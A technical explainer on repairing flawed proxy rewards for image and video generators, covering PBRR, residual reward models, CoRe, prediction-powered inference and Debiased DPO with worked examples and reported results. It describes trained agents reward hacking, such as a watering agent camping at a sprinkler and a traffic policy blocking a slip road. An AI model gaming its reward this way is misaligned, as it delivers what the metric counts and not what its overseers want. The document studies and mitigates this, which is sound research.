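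SRPO removes only biases that affect both scores equally, so if a reward model associates redness with realism, that part of the bias remains. The human evaluators rated realism, the same quality that the added words described, so the size of the improvement is less surprising. The most important limit is that developers have to know which quality is missing and be able to name it. If nobody has noticed that a video judge favours still clips, developers have no reason to add words about movement.

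## Learning a correction to add to the proxy reward

Developers who cannot name a proxy reward's fault can still keep the proxy and use human comparisons to learn what it gets wrong. The corrected reward is

$$\hat r(c,x) = r_{\text{proxy}}(c,x) + g(c,x),$$

where $g$ is a correction, typically a neural network, that developers fit to human labels while the proxy stays fixed. ArtifactReward, which Hong and colleagues added to HPS, is a correction of this kind. Human labels can also correct the training loss directly and leave the reward alone.

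The additive form alone requires no assumptions, because any reward can be written as the proxy plus a correction $g$. The labels determine $g$ only up to a constant for each prompt, as with any reward learned from comparisons.

Under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, adding $g$ to the reward multiplies the best generator's probabilities by $e^{g/\beta}$, before they are rescaled to sum to 1. If $\beta = 1$ and $g$ is 2.39 lower for one clip than for another, the correction makes the first clip about 11 times less likely relative to the second. Errors in $g$ are exponentiated too. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.5 in $g$ for one clip changes its probability relative to another clip by a factor of about 150.

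### Why a correction might need fewer labels than a new reward

The argument for learning $g$ instead of a whole new reward has three premises: the proxy is mostly right, its errors are simpler than the full reward, and the human labels cover outputs that the proxy scores wrongly.

A proxy that is mostly right can still produce terrible results, because an agent trained on it can learn to exploit its errors. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) used a small grid world where an agent should water nine tomato plants. The proxy correctly rewards watering, but it also rewards standing at a sprinkler, from which the tomatoes only look watered. An agent trained on this proxy goes to the sprinkler and stays there. The proxy is wrong about only one square, so a small correction is enough. When they replaced the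 proxy with a neural network with random weights, their correction method no longer came close to the best possible performance. They recommend learning a reward from scratch in that case.

Simple errors take fewer labels to correct because each label helps estimate the same few unknowns. Suppose a team collects 200 labels comparing frozen clips with moving ones, and 80% of them favour the moving clip. If stillness is the judge's only error, the estimated true reward gap is 1.39, with a margin of error of 0.35. If the judge makes ten unrelated errors and the team divides its labels evenly among them, the margin of error for each grows to about 1.1. With enough unrelated errors, $g$ becomes as hard to learn as the reward itself, and starting from the proxy doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

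Labels can also miss the error. If every labelled pair contains two frozen clips, no label can show that people prefer movement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested the method from *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) on the tomato task. The method took both runs in each pair from the current agent, which always headed for the sprinkler. The preferred runs were those that happened to pass more tomatoes on the way, so the correction raised the reward for those squares. The agent then took the same route again and never explored the other half of the grid, and more labels of this kind did not help.

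### Preference-Based Reward Repair

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' own method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), looks for errors by comparing the system in training with a separate reference system. Both systems are policies, which choose actions in a simulated environment and correspond to generators. People would judge trajectories, which are complete records of a run and correspond to a generator's outputs. The reference policy doesn't have to perform well, and in most of their tasks it imitates a few demonstrations or past human decisions.

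PBRR repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward, which at the start is the proxy alone.
2. Run this policy and the reference policy $k$ times each, and pair every trajectory from one with every trajectory from the other.
3. Collect a preference for each of the $k^2$ pairs and add it to the labels from earlier rounds.
4. Fit a new $g$ to all the labels so far, add it to the original proxy, and return to step 1.

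The comparison is informative because a policy that exploits the proxy usually gets a higher proxy reward than the reference policy. If people nevertheless prefer the reference, the proxy must have ranked that pair wrongly.

To fit $g$, PBRR sorts the labelled pairs into $\mathcal{D}^+$, where the original proxy ranks the two outputs as the human label does, and $\mathcal{D}^-$, where it ranks them the other way. With $x_w$ for the preferred output, $x_l$ for the other one and ties left out, the loss is

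$$\mathcal{L}(g) = -\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(\hat r(x_w) - \hat r(x_l)\big) + \frac{\lambda_1}{|\mathcal{D}^+|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}^+}\big[g(x_w)^2 + g(x_l)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|\mathcal{D}^-|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}^-} g(x_w)^2.$$

The sum over $\mathcal{D}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The paper omits the minus sign, and minimising the loss as printed would make the corrected reward fit the labels as badly as possible.

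The penalty on $\mathcal{D}^+$ keeps $g$ close to zero for both outputs when the proxy already ranks them correctly. This protects the parts of the proxy that work, but it also treats correctly ranked outputs as correctly scored. A proxy can score the better output higher by far too large or too small a margin.

The penalty on $\mathcal{D}^-$ applies only to the preferred output. To reverse a wrong ranking, $g$ can either raise the reward of the output people preferred or lower the reward of the one they rejected. Only the first change is penalised, so the loss favours the second. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose this design because most known cases of reward hacking involve a proxy reward that is too high.

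Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set the penalty weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to 10 divided by the number of pairs in $\mathcal{D}^+$. Both penalties therefore weaken as pairs are added, so the labels can eventually override the assumption that errors are overratings.

### A frozen clip and a moving clip

Suppose a proxy reward model gives a frozen clip 3.0 and a moving clip 2.0, but 80% of people prefer the moving one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an 80% preference requires the moving clip's reward to be higher by $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. The proxy scores it 1.0 lower, so the correction $g$ must raise the moving clip's reward by 2.39 relative to the frozen clip's.

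The labels on this pair don't determine how to divide the shift between the two clips. The division matters for other clips, such as an untested clip for the same prompt that the proxy scores 2.5.

| Correction | Frozen clip | Moving clip | Untested clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Raise the moving clip | 3.00 | 4.39 | 2.50 |
| Divide the shift equally | 1.81 | 3.19 | 2.50 |
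| Lower the frozen clip | 0.61 | 2.00 | 2.50 |

All three corrections predict the same 80% preference. If $g$ raises the moving clip's score, the generator learns to copy that clip, and the frozen clip still scores higher than the untested one. If $g$ lowers the frozen clip's score, the untested clip scores highest, so the generator will make clips like it, which people can judge in the next round. PBRR aims for this outcome, with the whole 2.39 subtracted from the frozen clip's score.

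In practice, people disagree about this pair, which complicates the result. If 100 people label it, 80 favour the moving clip, and their labels go into $\mathcal{D}^-$, where the loss penalises changes to the moving clip's score. The other 20 favour the frozen clip, as the proxy does, so their labels go into $\mathcal{D}^+$, where the loss penalises changes to both scores. With equal weights, the penalty for changing the moving clip's score is twice that for changing the frozen clip's. The full shift with the smallest penalty lowers the frozen clip by 1.59, to 1.41, and raises the moving clip by 0.80, to 2.80. The moving clip then scores above the untested clip, which removes the incentive to explore. At the penalty weights PBRR would use with these 100 labels, the total shift also falls slightly short, at 2.29.

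Unanimous labels cause the opposite problem. If all 100 people chose the moving clip, the loss would keep falling as $g$ lowered the frozen clip's score, so something else, such as a limit on training time, would have to stop the score from falling indefinitely.

PBRR can also stop improving before it finds the best output. Suppose people would like a fourth clip best, but the proxy scores it only 1.0. Once $g$ has lowered the frozen clip to 0.61, the generator makes the clip that scores 2.5. If people prefer that clip to the reference clip, their labels match the proxy's ranking and don't change $g$. The generator never makes the fourth clip, so nobody finds out that the proxy underrates it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct an equivalent example with four possible actions, where PBRR beats the reference policy but never finds the best action.

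### How PBRR performed

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four simulated control tasks whose proxies are known to cause reward hacking.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | What a policy trained on it does | Labels per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic policy | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
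| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed | Blocks the slip road so that other cars can't join | 361 |
| Tomato watering | Rewards visiting the sprinkler | Stays at the sprinkler | 361 |

A program with access to the true reward, rather than a person, sampled each preference from the Bradley–Terry model. The experiment therefore tests a proxy reward and feedback on the current policy's behaviour, but not human labels.

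They compared PBRR with four other methods that collect preferences. Two learn a reward from scratch, and one of these also keeps the policy close to the reference policy. The other two learn a correction as Cao and colleagues do, and one of them adds the same constraint. Another baseline collects no labels and trains on the original proxy reward while staying close to the reference policy.

After two rounds of correction, PBRR clearly outperformed every alternative on three tasks but only matched learning from scratch on the traffic task. By the end of training, it matched or beat every other method on every task, and its policies were better than the reference policy throughout. Its performance was also steadier, whereas some alternatives reached a similar level and then got worse with more labels. That decline is dangerous for a team that can't measure the true reward, because it wouldn't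 know when to stop.

The main comparison used three runs per method. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later added six more, and PBRR's advantage over each baseline was statistically significant in at least one round of every task except traffic. No baseline was significantly better than PBRR in any round after the first labels arrived.

Both halves of the method contributed to its performance. Replacing PBRR's loss with the ordinary preference loss made performance lower and less stable. In the tomato task, this version raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, and the agent learned to copy that policy instead of looking for the remaining plants. The methods based on Cao and colleagues' work were still less efficient than PBRR when they used its loss, except in the traffic task. Removing one of the separate penalties hurt performance only in the pandemic and insulin tasks.

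PBRR still worked when the proxy underrated good behaviour. In one test, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues made the tomato proxy penalise the agent for visiting three of the nine plants. PBRR eventually came close to the best possible performance, but needed more labels than before.

The corrected rewards were not always safe to optimise further. New policies trained for the same number of steps as before did well on the three larger tasks. But the insulin policy deteriorated with much longer training, which suggests that it was exploiting errors left in the corrected reward.

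Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the correction network's size and learning rate using comparisons that included trajectories from a policy trained on the true reward. A team with only a flawed proxy and some human labels could not do this, so the results are harder to reproduce than they look.

PBRR's theoretical guarantees are narrower than its experiments. The paper proves that a version with extra exploration learns about as efficiently as an earlier method, but does not test that version on these tasks. For the version it does test, the paper proves that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. That proof requires noise-free preferences on every possible pair of trajectories from the two policies.

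### Residual Reward Models

Cao and colleagues developed their method for robots. It also adds a learned correction to a fixed proxy, but the correction network receives the proxy's score as an input:

$$\hat r(x) = r_{\text{proxy}}(x) + g\big(x,\, r_{\text{proxy}}(x)\big).$$

This makes some large errors easy to fix. If a proxy has its sign reversed, the network can learn to subtract twice the proxy's score. Cao and colleagues tried this on a task where a robot arm presses a button. Training on the reversed proxy alone failed, whereas training on the corrected reward led to a 100% success rate. The method also worked with a proxy that returned random values. PBRR failed with a random network, but the two experiments used different tasks, label schedules and ways of choosing pairs, so the results may not conflict.

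Cao and colleagues limit $g$ to values between −1 and 1, which prevents extreme corrections but also rules out some necessary ones. In the frozen clip example, $g$ could change the difference between the clips' scores by at most 2.0, but the correction requires 2.39. The corrected gap would be at most 1.0, so the predicted share of people who prefer the moving clip would be at most 73% instead of 80%. The limit matters less for robots, because their rewards add up over many time steps. Cao and colleagues also divide the proxy by its standard deviation when that exceeds 1. If the standard deviation across clips were 2, the proxy scores would become 1.5 and 1.0, and the required shift of 1.89 would be within the limit.

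In most of their experiments, a program with access to the true reward supplied the labels. They compared their method with PEBBLE, which learns a reward from preferences without a proxy. On the robot-arm tasks, they usually provided 50 labels every 5,000 training steps. When they cut this to 5, PEBBLE's average success rate fell below 60%, while the versions of their method with a proxy written by hand or by a language model stayed at 85% or above.

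Wrong labels reduced success more than missing ones did. On the button task, with 10% of the labels wrong, a hand-written proxy plus a learned correction succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 16.0% for a similar method without a proxy. With 15% wrong, success fell to 46.0% with the proxy and 2.3% without it.

Cao and colleagues also ran a test with five volunteers, which comes closer than the PBRR experiments to sparse live correction of a proxy. The volunteers compared pairs of short animations of a robot arm opening a window. They gave 400 labels in total, 20 every 10,000 steps, and each batch affected the rest of the run. The proxy was the distance between the robot's hand and the object. With the correction, the robot learned faster and succeeded more often than with PEBBLE.

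This evidence is encouraging but weak. It covers one task and five runs. The pairs came from a store of past behaviour, so some labels may have applied to outdated versions of the policy. The interface also displayed each animation's total reward as a guide, so the volunteers may have relied partly on that number instead of their own judgement.

### CoRe

*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) also adds two rewards together, but it uses no human labels. A language model writes the first reward as code. The second is a residual, a neural network that takes images of the scene as input and is trained on a vision-language model's choices between short videos. Because those choices are proxy labels, the experiment cannot show whether human labels could correct the coded reward.

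The same preference labels also help select the written reward. The language model proposes four versions at a time, and CoRe keeps the one that agrees with the most labels. In Ni and colleagues' example, a robot has to hit a nail with a hammer. Selecting the reward by how successfully the robot drives the nail in can produce a robot that strikes with the handle. Selecting by preference can rule this out if the judge objects to the handle. Choosing among four candidates takes far fewer labels than training a network, so a team with very few human labels could use them for this selection.

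CoRe's most useful evidence concerns the premise that a correction can be simpler than a full reward. Ni and colleagues trained robots with each part alone and with both together. Success rates on four of their tasks were:

| Task | Written reward only | Residual only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59.3% | 8.7% | 100% |
| Turn a dial | 89.0% | 36.0% | 98.0% |
| Hammer a nail | 54.0% | 49.3% | 98.0% |
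| Insert a peg | 88.0% | 36.0% | 100% |

In the button-pressing task, the residual was almost useless alone, but adding it to the written reward raised the success rate by 41 points. The 500 labels were too few for the network to learn the whole task, but enough for it to learn what the written reward lacked. Each figure averages only three runs. Three tasks with cloth, rope and water needed only 150 or 200 labels each.

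Measured against how much of the task the robot had completed, these labels were correct on 51.5% of pairs and wrong on 15.0%. The judge gave no preference on the rest. When it chose, it was right 77% of the time. Ni and colleagues did not train the residual on pairs the judge labelled incomparable. Letting human annotators skip pairs in the same way might improve a small set of labels, but it would also remove information about which outputs are equally good.

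### Applying a learned correction to media generators

None of these experiments trained an image, video or audio generator. In some ways generators are an easier case. In control tasks, a person judges a long trajectory, and the learning algorithm has to work out which of its hundreds of steps led to that judgment. A media reward model usually scores the whole output once, so $g$ can also score it once.

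Video inputs are much harder to learn from, though. PBRR's correction network received between 36 and 312 numbers for each moment of a simulation, whereas a short video contains millions of pixel values. A network trained from scratch on a few hundred labelled pairs of videos could fit the labels using irrelevant details. A practical correction would have to use a pretrained network's features or a few measurements, such as the amount of movement. Using measurements brings back SRPO's limitation that someone has to think of the right thing to measure.

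The frozen copy of the generator is the obvious choice for PBRR's reference policy. Annotators would compare each new clip with one that the frozen copy made for the same prompt. Once reward hacking has set in, these comparisons should expose it well. Early in training, the two clips may look almost the same, and the labels would be close to random. Later, if the generator becomes clearly better than the frozen copy, every label will favour the new clip and PBRR will stop learning, even if the proxy still misses what would make the clips better. A team could then replace the frozen copy with a more recent checkpoint, but PBRR's experiments kept the reference fixed.

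Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also found that a policy with random weights worked about as well as their usual reference. This is unlikely to hold for media, because an untrained video generator produces noise. People and any reasonable reward model would both rank noise last, so the labels would not reveal any errors in the reward model.

PBRR tends to lower scores rather than raise them, which suits many known failures of media reward models, such as overrating saturated colours or still clips. It is less suited to reward models trained on old clips, which can miss fine detail and longer motion, because correcting them means raising the scores of good outputs. PBRR can learn this, but more slowly. If a prompt's group contains only the two clips from the labelled pair, raising one clip's score has the same effect as lowering the other's by the same amount, because the generator's training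 depends only on the difference between their scores.

The label counts are the least transferable result. PBRR's smallest round used 361 labels and its largest used 6,241, over 30 times the 200 in the running example. However, it pairs every trajectory with every other one, so the 361 labels cover only 38 trajectories. A media team would learn more by spreading its labels over more prompts and clips, so the counts are hard to compare.

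The simulated labels were probably also less noisy than real ones. PBRR's performance fell when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues made the tomato labels noisier, so that a pair with a 90% chance of being labelled correctly now had a 75% chance. People's preferences between two clips are often at least that noisy.

Each PBRR round also trains a new policy, which takes little compute in a simulator but a lot for a large video generator. Continuing to train the current generator would take less, but it would keep any behaviors it had learned from the uncorrected reward until further training removed them. In either case, the team would need new human labels after each correction, because the generator will start to exploit whatever errors remain in $g$.

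## Removing the bias of proxy labels statistically

A learned correction has to model where the proxy goes wrong. If a team only needs an average, such as how often people prefer a new generator to an old one, it can remove the proxy's bias without knowing the cause. A training loss is also an average, so the same method can correct the loss of a generator trained on proxy labels.

### Correcting an average

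Suppose each of the 10,000 pairs in the running example contains one clip from a new generator and one from the old generator. The model judge picks the new generator's clip in 70% of the pairs. On the 200 pairs that people also labelled, the judge picks it in 71% and people pick it in 58%, so the judge overstates the new generator's win rate by 13 percentage points. Because the team sampled those 200 pairs at random, 13 points is an unbiased estimate of the overstatement across all 10,000. The corrected win rate is 70 − 13 = 57%.

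Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea into a general method. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the judge prefers the new clip in pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $z_i$ be the human label in the same form. With $M$ pairs in total, of which $n$ have human labels, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\text{all}} q_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (z_i - q_i).$$

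Their own formula takes the first average over only the unlabelled pairs, which makes almost no difference when people have labelled 2% of the pairs. If the labelled pairs are a random sample, the judge's average on them differs from its average on all pairs only by chance. The judge's two averages therefore cancel in expectation and leave the human win rate, however biased the judge is.

The proof requires that the labelled pairs come from the same pool as the others and that the team didn't use those labels to build the judge. If the team had rewritten the judge's instructions until the judge agreed with these 200 labels, the measured bias would be too small. A team that deliberately chooses which pairs to label has to reweight them.

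The correction removes the bias but adds little precision. The judge and people disagree on 40 of the 200 pairs. In 33 of these the judge chose the new clip and the person chose the old one, and in the other 7 it was the other way round. The difference $z_i - q_i$ has a variance of $0.20 - 0.13^2 \approx 0.183$, so the standard error of the corrected rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.183}{200} + \frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.031,$$

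or 3.1 points. The 200 human labels alone would give 58% with a standard error of 3.5 points. Reaching 3.1 points with human labels alone would take about 260 of them, so the 10,000 judge labels are worth only about 60 human labels. Collecting more judge labels would hardly help, because the 200 human labels account for almost all of the remaining uncertainty.

The judge's uncorrected average is about 13 points too high, although its standard error is only 0.5 points. The corrected rate is far less precise, with a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 63%. The correction does not identify which of the other 9,800 judge labels are wrong.

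### Giving the proxy a weight

An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. Suppose people and the judge each choose the new clip half the time but agree on only 60% of pairs. The difference between their labels then has a variance of 0.40, compared with 0.25 for the human labels alone, so the team would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the proxy a weight $\lambda$:

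$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} z_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} q_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} q_i\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of unlabelled pairs. This version starts from the human average and adjusts it for the luck of the draw. In the running example, the judge's 71% on the labelled pairs is slightly above its 70% overall, which suggests that the sample happened to favour the new generator. The human average of 58% should therefore come down a little. The term in brackets is zero on average, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method.

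The weight with the lowest variance is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(z,q)}{(1+n/N)\operatorname{Var}(q)},$$

which a team can estimate from its own labels. In the running example it is about 0.62. The estimate becomes 57.4% with a standard error of 2.8 points, as precise as about 306 human labels. Weighting therefore raises the value of the judge's labels from about 60 human labels to about 106.

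The table shows how many human labels alone would be equivalent to 200 human labels plus unlimited judge labels, if people and the judge each choose the new clip half the time.

| Agreement | Worth with a weight of 1 | Best weight | Worth with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 125 | 0.2 | 208 |
| 75% | 200 | 0.5 | 267 |
| 80% | 250 | 0.6 | 313 |
| 90% | 500 | 0.8 | 556 |
| 95% | 1,000 | 0.9 | 1,053 |

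Below 75% agreement, the unweighted method is worse than using no judge. Agreement rates in VGI-Bench ran from 69% to 80%, so this is a real risk for video. With the best weight, using the judge never makes the estimate worse in large samples, but it saves many human labels only when agreement is very high. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies the same weighted estimator to evaluation. Because the estimator removes any constant bias, a metric that consistently scores too high can save more labels than an unbiased one that tracks human choices less closely.

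In simulations with 10,000 unlabelled points, Angelopoulos and colleagues varied the noise in the predictions. The weighted method behaved like the original when the predictions were accurate and like ordinary estimation when they were poor. It clearly outperformed both at intermediate noise.

Human disagreement also limits how many human labels a judge can save. Suppose 80% of people prefer the new clip in half of the pairs and 20% prefer it in the other half. A judge that always picks the majority's choice would agree with a single human label 80% of the time. No judge could do better, yet 200 human labels combined with its judgments would be worth at most 313 human labels without a judge. An 80% agreement rate can therefore mean that the judge is flawed, that people disagree, or both.

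### Debiased DPO

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, apply this kind of correction to the DPO loss of an image generator. They treat DPO as a classification problem. For a pair of images A and B, $z$ is 1 if a person prefers A and 0 if the person prefers B. DPO computes a reward margin $m$ from the generator and its frozen copy, and predicts that A wins with probability $p = \sigma(m)$. The loss is the standard cross-entropy,

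$$\ell(m,z) = -z\log p - (1-z)\log(1-p) = \log(1+e^m) - z\,m.$$

The paper has a plus sign before $(1-z)$. With that sign, the loss would reward the generator for favouring A whenever people preferred B. The derivative in the paper's proof matches the standard formula, so the error may be only in the printed equation.

For any fixed generator, the loss is an average over pairs, so it can be corrected in the same way as a win rate. With $q_i$ now standing for the judge's label or its estimated probability that A wins, the Debiased DPO (DeDPO) loss is

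$$L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\text{all}} \ell(m_i,q_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}}\big[\ell(m_i,z_i) - \ell(m_i,q_i)\big].$$

The estimator is unbiased for any judge, even one that is always wrong, as long as the labelled pairs are a random sample. The average of $\ell(m_i,q_i)$ over the labelled pairs then has the same expected value as the average over all pairs. The two averages enter the estimator with opposite signs, so they cancel in expectation, leaving the expected loss on human labels.

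It is also possible to write the correction as a change to the labels. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the three terms for a labelled pair combine into one cross-entropy with a new target:

$$w_i = \begin{cases} q_i & \text{if the pair is unlabelled,}\\[2pt] q_i + \dfrac{M}{n}(z_i - q_i) & \text{if it is labelled.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 pairs have human labels, so $M/n = 10$. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.3 and a person chooses A, the target is $0.3 + 10 \times 0.7 = 7.3$. If the person chooses B, the target is $0.3 - 10 \times 0.3 = -2.7$.

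These targets are not probabilities, but their average is correct. For example, if all 10,000 pairs are alike, 60% of people prefer A, and the judge always gives A 0.3, then 600 of the 1,000 labelled pairs have a target of 7.3 and 400 have a target of −2.7. The other 9,000 pairs have a target of 0.3. The average is $(4{,}380 - 1{,}080 + 2{,}700)/10{,}000 = 0.6$, the true human preference. Pooling the human and judge labels would give 0.33.

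### A loss with no lower bound

On a pair with a target of 7.3, the loss at margin $m$ is $\log(1+e^m) - 7.3\,m$. It is 0.69 when the margin is zero and about −63 when the margin is 10. For large margins it is close to $-6.3\,m$, so it falls without limit and the pressure to increase the margin never fades. With an ordinary target of 1, the loss would never fall below zero, and that pressure would fade as the generator learned the preference. In a diffusion model, the margin can keep growing only if the generator's noise predictions for the rejected image keep getting worse, which Han and colleagues blame for manifold drift.

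If many similar pairs share the same margin, the unlabelled ones keep it from growing without limit. In the example of 10,000 similar pairs, the total loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.6. But a large network can memorise individual pairs, so it could increase the margins on the labelled pairs alone and drive the total loss towards minus infinity without learning anything about the others. An unbiased loss doesn't prevent this overfitting, because the proof of unbiasedness applies to a fixed generator, not to one that has already trained on the same labels.

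Pham and colleagues assume bounded margins in their theory, but they describe no mechanism that enforces a bound and don't mention clipping the targets. They use short runs and low learning rates, training Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$ and the larger SDXL for 100 steps at $2 \times 10^{-8}$. The optimiser for SD1.5, AdamW, also scales its updates by the recent size of the gradients, which limits the effect of a single extreme pair. These choices probably keep training stable, but the same loss could fail in a longer run.

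Clipping the targets to between 0 and 1 would restore a lower bound but undo the correction. Each labelled pair's target would become its human label, with 7.3 becoming 1 and −2.7 becoming 0. The loss would then be the same as pooling the human and judge labels, and the average target in the example would be 0.33.

A smaller proxy weight is a better compromise. Averaging the judge's loss over all pairs, as DeDPO does, is equivalent to a weight of $N/M$ in PPI++, or 0.9 in this example. Halving it to 0.45 would halve the pressure that remains at large margins and keep the loss unbiased. Only a weight of zero removes that pressure completely for every pair on which the judge and the person differ. The formula for the best weight comes from much smaller statistical models and would be hard to apply to every parameter of an image generator, but a team could estimate a rough value from how often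 the judge agrees with people.

### DeDPO's experiments

Pham and colleagues trained SD1.5 and SDXL on two sets of 5,000 image pairs. One set, FiFA-5K, is a filtered selection of existing human comparisons, and the other comes from HPDv2, a dataset of human image preferences. They kept the human labels on 25% of the pairs and replaced the rest with labels from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model. The experiment therefore tests proxy labels corrected by a limited number of human labels, but those human labels were stored rather than collected live, and 25% is a large share for labels that are meant to be sparse.

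They compared DeDPO with supervised fine-tuning and with DPO trained on the 1,250 human labels, on all 5,000 human labels, and on a mix of the human and Qwen labels. The table gives PickScore, averaged over images for 1,632 prompts.

| Training | Human labels | Qwen labels | SD1.5, FiFA | SDXL, FiFA | SD1.5, HPDv2 | SDXL, HPDv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1,250 | 0 | 21.64 | 22.01 | 21.48 | 21.60 |
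| DPO | 1,250 | 0 | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| DPO | 5,000 | 0 | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |
| DPO, mixed labels | 1,250 | 3,750 | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
| DeDPO | 1,250 | 3,750 | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.66 | 22.55 |

On FiFA-5K, DeDPO matched DPO trained on four times as many human labels, while mixing human and proxy labels without a correction did clearly worse. For SDXL, DeDPO had the best or joint best HPSv2 and aesthetic scores on both datasets, and for SD1.5 it had the best or joint best HPSv2 score on both. The HPDv2 results are less informative, because DPO gained almost nothing from the additional human labels. For SD1.5 on HPDv2, mixing the labels without a correction gave a higher PickScore than DeDPO.

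The improvements are small but larger than the random variation that Pham and colleagues measured. Across 15 test runs with different random seeds, DeDPO's PickScore had a standard deviation of 0.008 for SD1.5 and 0.009 for SDXL. If these runs repeated only the image generation and not the training, they would understate the true variation.

Pham and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, not people, to evaluate the trained generators. It compared SDXL images for 200 prompts. On general preference and visual appeal, it chose DeDPO's images about 57% of the time, chose those from DPO with all the human labels 27% to 31% of the time, and called the rest ties. Against DPO with mixed labels, DeDPO won 76% to 78% of the time.

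DeDPO's win over DPO trained on all the human labels is a reason for caution. DeDPO estimates the loss that DPO would have with human labels on every pair, so it shouldn't match human preferences better than full human labelling does. Gemini may share preferences with Qwen that the correction didn't remove. Qwen's disagreements with people also suggest this. Pham and colleagues found that Qwen gave more weight to the artistic style requested in the prompt, while people often chose the more photorealistic image even if it missed details. They also report that DeDPO's images follow prompts more closely than those from DPO on human labels alone, which would be odd if the correction had fully replaced Qwen's preferences with people's.

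**Different annotators.** Pham and colleagues also took proxy labels from CLIP, the kind of image-text model behind CLIPScore, and from the generator itself, whose reward margin predicts a winner for each pair. Qwen agreed with people on about 80% of pairs and CLIP on about 50%, no better than guessing. The PickScores on FiFA-5K were:

| Generator | Method | Generator's own labels | CLIP | Qwen |
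|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 | DPO, mixed labels | 21.79 | 21.46 | 21.71 |
| SD1.5 | DeDPO | 21.84 | 21.90 | 21.91 |
| SDXL | DPO, mixed labels | 22.60 | 22.50 | 22.61 |
| SDXL | DeDPO | 22.62 | 22.57 | 22.83 |

DeDPO outperformed mixing in four of the six comparisons on HPDv2. Using the generator's own labels as the proxy violates the assumption that the proxy is independent of the human labels. If the generator has already learned the human labels, its predictions match them, so the measured bias shrinks towards zero.

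The CLIP result for SD1.5 is hard to explain as bias removal. With a quarter of the pairs labelled by humans, DeDPO's proxy weight is 0.75. At that weight, the formula for an average implies that 1,250 human labels plus 3,750 CLIP labels that are right half the time should be worth only about 710 human labels. Yet DeDPO with CLIP scored 21.90, while DPO on the 1,250 human labels alone scored 21.76. Something else about the loss or the additional image pairs must have helped. For SDXL, DeDPO with CLIP and DPO on the human labels alone both scored 22.57.

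Even with Qwen's 80% agreement, the same calculation gives a value of about 1,470 human labels, or 1,710 with the best weight, both well below 5,000. Statistical efficiency alone therefore can't explain why DeDPO matches full human labelling. The match may be due more to how little PickScore changes with additional labels.

The scaling experiments support this explanation. When Pham and colleagues increased the FiFA training set from 5,000 to 100,000 pairs and kept 25% human labels, DeDPO had 20 times as many human labels, but its PickScore did not improve (21.91 before, 21.87 after). They suggest that the larger sets contain noisier comparisons, which may also contribute.

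Another test kept the human labels at about 1,200 and increased the Qwen labels from 3,800 to 98,800. DeDPO's PickScore stayed between 21.89 and 21.96, while DPO with mixed labels peaked at 21.82 and then fell to 21.69. The theory predicts a flat result because the human labels limit the precision. At the largest size, $M/n$ is about 83, so a judge value of 0.3 and a human label of 1 would produce a target of about 59, yet training didn't collapse. If training drew pairs at random with the main settings, the generator saw each labelled pair only once or twice, so it had little chance to memorise it.

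**Random errors.** To compare DeDPO with methods designed for noisy labels, Pham and colleagues also made artificial proxy labels by flipping 20% of the human ones at random. The PickScores for SD1.5 on FiFA-5K were:

| Method | Qwen labels | Random flips |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, mixed labels | 21.71 | 21.49 |
| IPO | 21.52 | 21.51 |
| Label smoothing | 21.64 | 21.62 |
| Distributionally robust DPO | 21.63 | 21.66 |
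| DeDPO | 21.91 | 21.72 |

Label smoothing makes the targets less certain, distributionally robust DPO trains against the worst plausible errors, and IPO is a variant of DPO with a different loss. None of them uses the human labels to measure the proxy's bias. DeDPO scored highest with both kinds of label.

Pham and colleagues argue that DeDPO is particularly suited to systematic errors like Qwen's. But its advantage over mixing was about the same with Qwen's errors (0.20) as with random ones (0.23). Random errors also did more damage than Qwen's at the same rate, and left DeDPO slightly below DPO trained only on the 1,250 human labels. Qwen may have made most of its mistakes on close pairs, where choosing the wrong image matters less, while random flips also reversed obvious choices.

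### When proxies can reduce the number of human labels

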